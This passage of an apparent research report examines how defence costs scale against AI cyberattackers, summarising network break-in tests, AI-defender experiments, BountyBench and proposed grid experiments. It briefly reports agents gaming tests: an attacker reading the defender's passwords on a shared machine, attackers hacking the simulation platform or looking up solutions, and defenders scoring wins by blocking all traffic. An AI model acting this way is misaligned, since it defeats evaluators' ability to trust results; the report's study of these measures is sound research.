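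Skill can matter more than all these differences in budget. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network AISI has built. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier networks, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. Both models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

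Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The paper also reports that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network.

The same defences stopped every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol but none by the newer models. As with AISI's Cooling Tower network, this gain in skill has no known equivalent amount of computing, so the result cannot give a value for ε. It does show that a network can lose its protection very quickly if its owner changes nothing while attackers get better models.

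### Networks with active defenders

Most tests of AI attackers have used networks that do not change during the attack. As of July 2026, the networks built by AISI still had no defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) added AI agents that secured a network, watched it and responded while an AI attacker was at work. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by the company where several of the researchers work.

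The first tests used networks of 6 and 30 machines and lasted an hour. The attacker tried to collect a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from each machine. With no defender, it collected all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of the 30 on the large one. A defender on one machine reduced the total to 4 on the small network. On the large one, the attacker still collected 18 to 21 flags because it could use other machines with the same weakness.

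When the defenders covered every machine, the attacker collected no flags on either network, whether each machine had its own defending agent or one central agent controlled them all.

| Defence covering every machine | Cost for 6 machines | Cost for 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent per machine | $11 | $63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one central agent | $2.81 | $1.31 |
| alias2-mini, one agent per machine | $51 | $2.15 |
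| alias2-mini, one central agent | $6.41 | $2.05 |

In the first row, the cost is nearly six times as high for five times as many machines, as one would expect if every machine needs its own protection. The second row suggests that a central agent can apply the same settings to many machines at no extra cost. The third row makes little sense as a general rule, because it would mean that 30 agents cost far less than 6. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each arrangement, so chance differences in the agents' behaviour could easily account for changes of this size.

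The defenders achieved complete success on the large network by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This would also have shut out customers, but the score counted only stolen flags. In the automatic patching experiments with the pharmacy application, defenders had likewise stopped some attacks by breaking the program. The $1.31 cost is therefore not an estimate of the cost of protecting a network while keeping it usable.

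Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *CyberWorld*, studied the effect of network size in a simpler simulation. They trained defenders to place decoy machines in the path of scripted attackers. The best-performing defenders first learned to predict how the network would behave, then practised mostly on those predictions. They reached a useful level of performance after 3,600 to 15,800 steps in the simulated network. Defenders trained with a standard method took 2.3 to 3.1 million steps and sometimes failed to reach that level.

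Among the runs that succeeded, the number of practice sessions needed stayed roughly constant as the network grew from 15 to 100 machines. This is encouraging for large organisations, but the fixed training budget became restrictive at 100 machines, so leaving out the failed runs probably makes growth in the number of sessions look slower than it was. The number of machines also measures what the defender has to protect. The scripted attackers did not become more capable as the network grew, so the result provides no evidence about ε for stronger attackers.

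Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran longer tests on two professional training networks. The first resembled a company's network. With no defender, the attacker took control of 11 machines in just over four hours. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, it took control of 6 and needed about 12 hours. The defender had changed many passwords but left the default ones on the system that recorded security events, and the attacker used them to regain access. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker again took control of 11 machines, in under five hours, and the defender accidentally locked itself out of its own computer.

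The second network represented a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker eventually took control of 16 machines when there was no defender, and none against either defender. This comparison overstates the defenders' effect, because the attacker had about 48 hours over five sessions without a defender, but only about seven hours against one defender and five against the other. In its first four-hour session without a defender, it took only three machines. The network was also well secured to begin with. Alias2-mini put many of its measures in the wrong places, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its success mainly to existing protections.

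Both defenders had advantages that a real one might share, including a map of the network and the administrators' passwords, and they had half an hour to prepare. Even so, alias2-mini used 66 agents on the first network without changing the factory passwords, which shows how a single oversight can undo a large amount of defensive work. More computing power is useful to a defender only if it helps find the weak point.

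The researchers argue that AI defenders will keep such tests challenging because improvements in AI models will strengthen both sides equally. That would make ε equal to 1 for growth in model capability. Their experiments cannot test this because only the defender changed. The stronger defender did better on one network and no better on the others, so it is still unclear how much a defender would have to improve to offset a stronger attacker.

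## How the relationship could be tested for AI

To measure ε directly, researchers would have to let AI attackers and defenders compete on the same system, vary each side's resources, and record how much defence is needed to keep the risk at a chosen level. Howe and colleagues did this for small models that classify text. None of the whole-network experiments described above did this, mostly because they varied only one side.

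### Setting up the contest

Researchers would first choose a harm level, such as a 10 per cent chance that an attacker copies a company's customer database within a day. They would need several dozen different networks, since they would learn little about other networks from a hundred contests on one.

Each agent should know its budget so that it can plan how to use it. The agents that Kassianik and colleagues tested did not know theirs. The contests should also take place in random order over a short period. When Kassianik and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on defensive problems had fallen from 91.4 to 78.8 per cent, and they could not isolate the cause. If all the low-budget attacks had come before such a change and all the high-budget attacks after it, the change would have looked like an effect of the budget.

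Agents sometimes find ways around the test. In one contest run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained passwords, on a computer that both agents shared. Other attackers attacked the platform that ran the simulation, and one looked up published solutions. The two sides therefore need separate machines, and testers need to check how each successful attack worked.

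Both sides must also be able to adapt. After each batch of contests, researchers could show the agents what happened and let them change their methods, until the success rate settles. The attacker should then get a last round against the finished defence, because real attackers can study a defence before they strike. Testing every method of attack against every method of defence would take many contests. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) describes a way to estimate a stable pair of strategies after measuring only 5 per cent of the pairings, or about 22 of the 441 in a game with 21 strategies on each side. The method also limits how much an attacker could gain by switching strategy, but only among the strategies the researchers included.

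### Finding the constant-risk curve

The results would form a grid. These success rates are invented.

| Attack budget | $3 of defence | $12 of defence | $50 of defence | $200 of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | 3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| $10 | 31% | 10% | 3% | 0.7% |
| $100 | 65% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| $1,000 | 88% | 65% | 31% | 10% |

The constant-risk curve runs down the diagonal, where the attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time. In a real experiment, few entries would be exactly 10 per cent, so researchers would estimate the required defence from the entries on either side.

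The entries far from the diagonal add little information. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI models scored the defences that other AI models had chosen. With a moderate budget, the mathematically optimal defence scored 5.43 and the next best 4.82, but the differences between defences shrank when the budget was very small or very large. Researchers could therefore start with a coarse grid and then add defence budgets close to the target.

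A hundred contests for each of the 16 entries would cost about $550,000 if every agent spent its whole budget, which a large AI company could easily afford. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) puts the cost of that run at $1.2 million. Almost three quarters of the $550,000 would go to the $1,000 attacks, so leaving out the most one-sided of those contests would save a lot.

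### Estimating ε

In base-10 logarithms, the attack budgets are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the required defences are 0.48, 1.08, 1.70 and 2.30. The slope of the best-fit line through these points is ε, which is about 0.61 here. Each tenfold rise in attack therefore requires about four times as much defence.

With 100 contests at a 10 per cent success rate, chance alone would make the required defence uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, if doubling the defence roughly halves the attacker's odds. Differences between networks and agents would add to this. Suppose that each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that one standard deviation is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. The standard error of the slope is

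0.30 / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the logarithm of each attack budget and x̄ is their average. The sum is 5 for these four budgets, so the standard error is 0.135 and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.87. That excludes 1, so defence needs would grow less than proportionally over this range.

With only two budgets, one ten times the other, the margin of error would be ±0.83. An estimate of 0.6 would then be compatible with anything from −0.2 to 1.4, a range too wide to support a conclusion.

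| Attack budgets | 95% margin for ε |
|---|---|
| 2, from $1 to $10 | ±0.83 |
| 4, from $1 to $10 | ±0.79 |
| 2, from $1 to $1,000 | ±0.28 |
| 4, from $1 to $1,000 | ±0.26 |
| 4, from $1 to $1,000, with the whole experiment repeated four times | ±0.13 |
| 7, from $1 to $1 million | ±0.11 |

A wide range of budgets matters much more than a large number of them, although two budgets can't reveal whether the curve bends.

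Standard regression software would give a misleadingly small margin here, about ±0.01, because it normally estimates uncertainty from how far the points lie from the line, and these four happen to lie almost exactly on it. Researchers should instead calculate the margin from the uncertainty they measured at each point.

### Separating attempts, resources and skill

The same grid can test different kinds of growth in attack capability. To test the effect of more attempts, researchers would send 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 separate attackers with $1 each. To test the effect of more resources, they would give a single attacker $1, $10, $100 and $1,000. Total attack spending is the same at each step, so any difference in the required defence comes from whether the money is split among many attackers or given to one.

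To test the effect of attacker skill, researchers would have successive AI models attack the same defending model with the same budget. They would then convert each gain in skill into the rise in spending that would have the same effect, where one exists. They should also test the better models at several budgets, because OpenAI's experiments with GPT-Red suggest that skilled attackers gain more from extra money.

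### Counting the full cost of defence

Computing can be a small part of the defender's costs. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, they would cost $100 million a year. In November 2026, outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies suggested that hurried patches were breaking things.

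An experiment can account for the disruption and work that defence causes by sending ordinary customers' requests through the network during the attack. Each request wrongly blocked, each hour a server was down, and each hour people spent checking alarms and making repairs would count against the defender. Defenders could then no longer win without penalty by making every server unreachable, as some did in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

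Suppose these other costs grew in proportion to the attack.

| Attack | Computing for defence | Repairs, false alarms and outages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| $10 | $12 | $10 | $22 |
| $100 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

ε for the total is 0.83 instead of 0.61. With the same uncertainty, the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.09, so the experiment would no longer rule out proportional growth.

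### Threats to validity

If the test attackers waste a larger share of their money as their budgets grow, ε will look too low. Suppose each tenfold rise in budget increases an attacker's useful effort only fivefold. An ε of 0.61 measured against budget would then be 0.87 measured against useful effort, and a company that relied on the lower figure would be unprepared for attackers who spend their money well. Something like this happened in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attacker's software condensed its records and lost passwords it had already found, so it repeated earlier work. The attackers also set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy, which probably made the defenders look better than they were. Having skilled human attackers work alongside the AI on some of the networks could show how much the test attackers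 were missing.

Rare catastrophes are harder to include. Suppose 1,000 simulated attacks cause an average loss of $100, but each attack also has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The experiment would probably not produce the large loss, although it adds $1,000 to the true average. Researchers would need about 3,000 contests without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of one is below even one in 1,000. They could instead measure earlier steps, such as how often an attacker gains control of a company's backups, but they would have to assume how often those steps lead to disaster.

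ε may also change along the curve. In the worked example it is about 0.6 in every part of the range, but the uncertainty is so large that the data could not rule out a fall from 1.1 to 0.1. Checking for a bend takes more budgets or many more contests at each one.

Predictions beyond the tested budgets quickly become too uncertain to be useful. If the same line continued to an attack budget of $1 million, the required defence would be about $13,500, with a 95 per cent interval from $800 to $230,000. That interval also assumes the line stays straight, which it would not for layers of defence that share a rare flaw. Researchers can at least test their line by using the cheaper contests to predict the results of the most expensive ones before running them.

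### BountyBench and other starting points

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested attack and defence on the same real software. It used 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Companies had paid rewards ("bug bounties") of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. AI agents tried to find flaws without hints, write working attacks on flaws described to them, and repair those flaws. A repair counted only if a known attack stopped working and the program still passed its tests, so an agent could not succeed just by breaking the software.

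| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with OpenAI's coding tools | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 with a plain command line | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's coding tools | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a plain command line | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Each model looked much better at defence than at attack when it used its maker's coding tools, but did slightly better at attack when it used a plain command line. The o3 agent with coding tools also refused some tasks, which may have lowered its attack score. A grid experiment would have to give both sides the best available tools, or it could measure tool quality instead of the effect of money.

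These scores do not give ε, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary the agents' budgets systematically and no attacker tried to get past an agent's repairs. Researchers could adapt the tests by giving a defender a set budget to find and repair flaws without hints, then giving an attacker a set budget to break into the repaired program. Hints about the type of flaw could also help scale the attacker's effort. They raised the total value of the flaws that agents found from $9,700 to $18,705, and there are fewer than 1,000 types, so an attacker with a large budget could try every one.

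The adapted test would need new flaws. Companies disclosed 85 per cent of the original flaws in 2024 and 2025, so models from late 2026 may have learned about them in training. Adding each new task can take tens of hours. The automatic scoring can also miss an attack that uses a flaw the researchers did not know about, unless the attack does something obvious such as deleting data or shutting down the server. Missed attacks would make the defence look stronger than it was.

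Researchers can avoid the memory problem by planting flaws of their own. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* describes the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but patched only 11 of those. Each completed task cost about $152 on average. The networks used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have the other missing element, a defender who responds during the attack. Combining these networks with BountyBench's checks that the software still works would provide most of what the grid experiment needs.

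### Staged access to stronger models

Companies sometimes give defenders early access to a new model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview in the project's first weeks. Comparing these partners with similar organisations that got access later could show how much the model reduced break-ins. But the early partners included makers of some of the world's most important software, so they probably differed from the others in many ways. To make the groups comparable, a developer could choose the first group by lottery when more organisations qualify than it can supply.

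The comparison would still understate the benefit if the early group's repairs protected both groups, as a browser patch would. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only flaws in software that each organisation writes for itself.

Early access for defenders shows how risk responds to defence, but ε also depends on how risk responds to attack. The release of a model that attackers can use might show this. Suppose break-ins rise 30 per cent when attack capability doubles and fall 20 per cent when defence doubles. The two elasticities are 0.38 and −0.32, so ε is about 1.2. However, a release usually helps both sides. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) describes a model whose launch in November 2026 came with a long list of flaws for defenders to fix.

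Break-ins may also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) does not regard the breaches of 2025 as a direct result of AI. By September 2026, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Data from 2025 may therefore be more useful as a baseline than as a test of AI's effects.

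### Prices and insurance claims

The price of a working exploit is a rough measure of how much an attacker must spend. OpenAI's 948 exploits cost about $1,270 each, and each let someone with limited access to a Linux computer take full control of it. But the vulnerabilities were already known, so this price is weak evidence of what it costs to attack a fully updated computer.

In a better test, the organisers would offer a public reward for breaking into a specified system and raise it until somebody succeeded. If the organisers spent different amounts protecting otherwise identical systems, the rewards would show how much each extra dollar spent on defence added to the cost of an attack. Attackers might wait for the reward to rise, but competition would discourage them from waiting too long.

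Existing bounty programmes are less useful for this test because their rules keep changing. According to Atkinson, curl ended its paid programme after poor reports, many written with AI, overwhelmed its maintainers, and the Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new reports. Black-market prices also depend on how many buyers there are, so an exploit can become more expensive without becoming harder to find.

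Insurers have records of losses and protection, since they ask customers about security before selling a policy. They could offer a free monitoring service to a random half of their customers and compare the claims. Large claims are rare, so this would probably require thousands of customers. Comparing well and badly protected customers would be less reliable, because insurers may refuse the worst risks. Atkinson warns that old claims are a poor guide to losses now that AI has made finding flaws cheap.

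### Times to exploit and patch

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. Researchers cannot calculate an elasticity from this average because negative numbers have no logarithm. They could instead use the share of flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is released, or within a week after its release.

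Data on patching are more detailed. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses over a billion repair records from the security company Qualys. The records cover flaws that attackers are known to have used, with each flaw counted once for every machine that has it.

| Year | Cases | Still open after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 45% |
| 2024 | 296 million | 27% |
| 2025 | 527 million | 35% |

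Abbasi concludes that manual repair has reached its limit, but Qualys sells software that automates repairs. The setback in 2025 was real, but over the whole period the number of cases closed within 28 days grew about ninefold, slightly faster than the total number of cases. We cannot calculate ε without knowing both what the extra repairs cost and how much attackers' efforts grew. The trend in repair time also depends on the measure used. Abbasi found that the median stayed at nine days, while Atkinson cites the same Verizon report as showing that the average time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

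Software makers could run a cleaner test when they release updates to randomly chosen groups of users in turn. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one person used a few hundred AI agents to break into 395 organisations through print-management software. The agents used two flaws that had become public four days earlier. If a randomly chosen group of users had received the update a day before the others, comparing the two groups' break-in rates would have shown how much a day's delay affected the risk. Nobody should delay an urgent patch for an experiment, but companies that already stagger their updates could analyse the results.

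### Questions for forecasters

Forecasting questions can track these quantities before anyone runs the full experiment. Each one needs a named source, a date and a threshold.

| Question | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Will the 2028 edition of *M-Trends* put the average time to exploit in 2027 below −14 days? | −7 days in 2025 |
| Will Verizon's 2028 breach report show more than 35% of known exploited flaws still open after 28 days? | 35% in 2025 |
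| For flaws added to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2027, will the median time from publication to listing be under three days? | 5 days in 2025 |
| On 31 December 2027, will Anthropic's public dashboard show patches for at least 25% of the open-source flaws it has disclosed? | 12% in November 2026 |
| By 31 December 2027, will an AI developer report making at least 100 working Linux exploits of this kind for under $100 each? | About $1,270 each in November 2026 |

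The catalogue figure comes from Rapid7 (2026), but anyone can recalculate it from public records. The question about Anthropic has to name the dashboard, because VulnCheck counts far fewer repairs. If a source stops publishing its figure or changes the calculation, the question should be cancelled.

The total number of disclosed flaws would be easy to forecast but hard to interpret. The 2026 total passed 100,000 in November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. Atkinson attributes part of the increase to VulnCheck registering a backlog of older flaws, and cites an estimate that only about 7 per cent of new disclosures need prompt attention because they are likely to attract attackers.

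Forecasters can also predict ε itself. The question could be whether the first qualifying grid experiment published by 31 December 2028 will have a 95 per cent interval for ε entirely below 1, entirely above 1, or including 1. To qualify, a study would need at least four attack budgets spanning a factor of 1,000, a fixed harm level, AI agents that adapt on both sides, and public data. It would also have to count lost usability and repair labour in the cost of defence. If no qualifying study were published by that date, the question would be cancelled.
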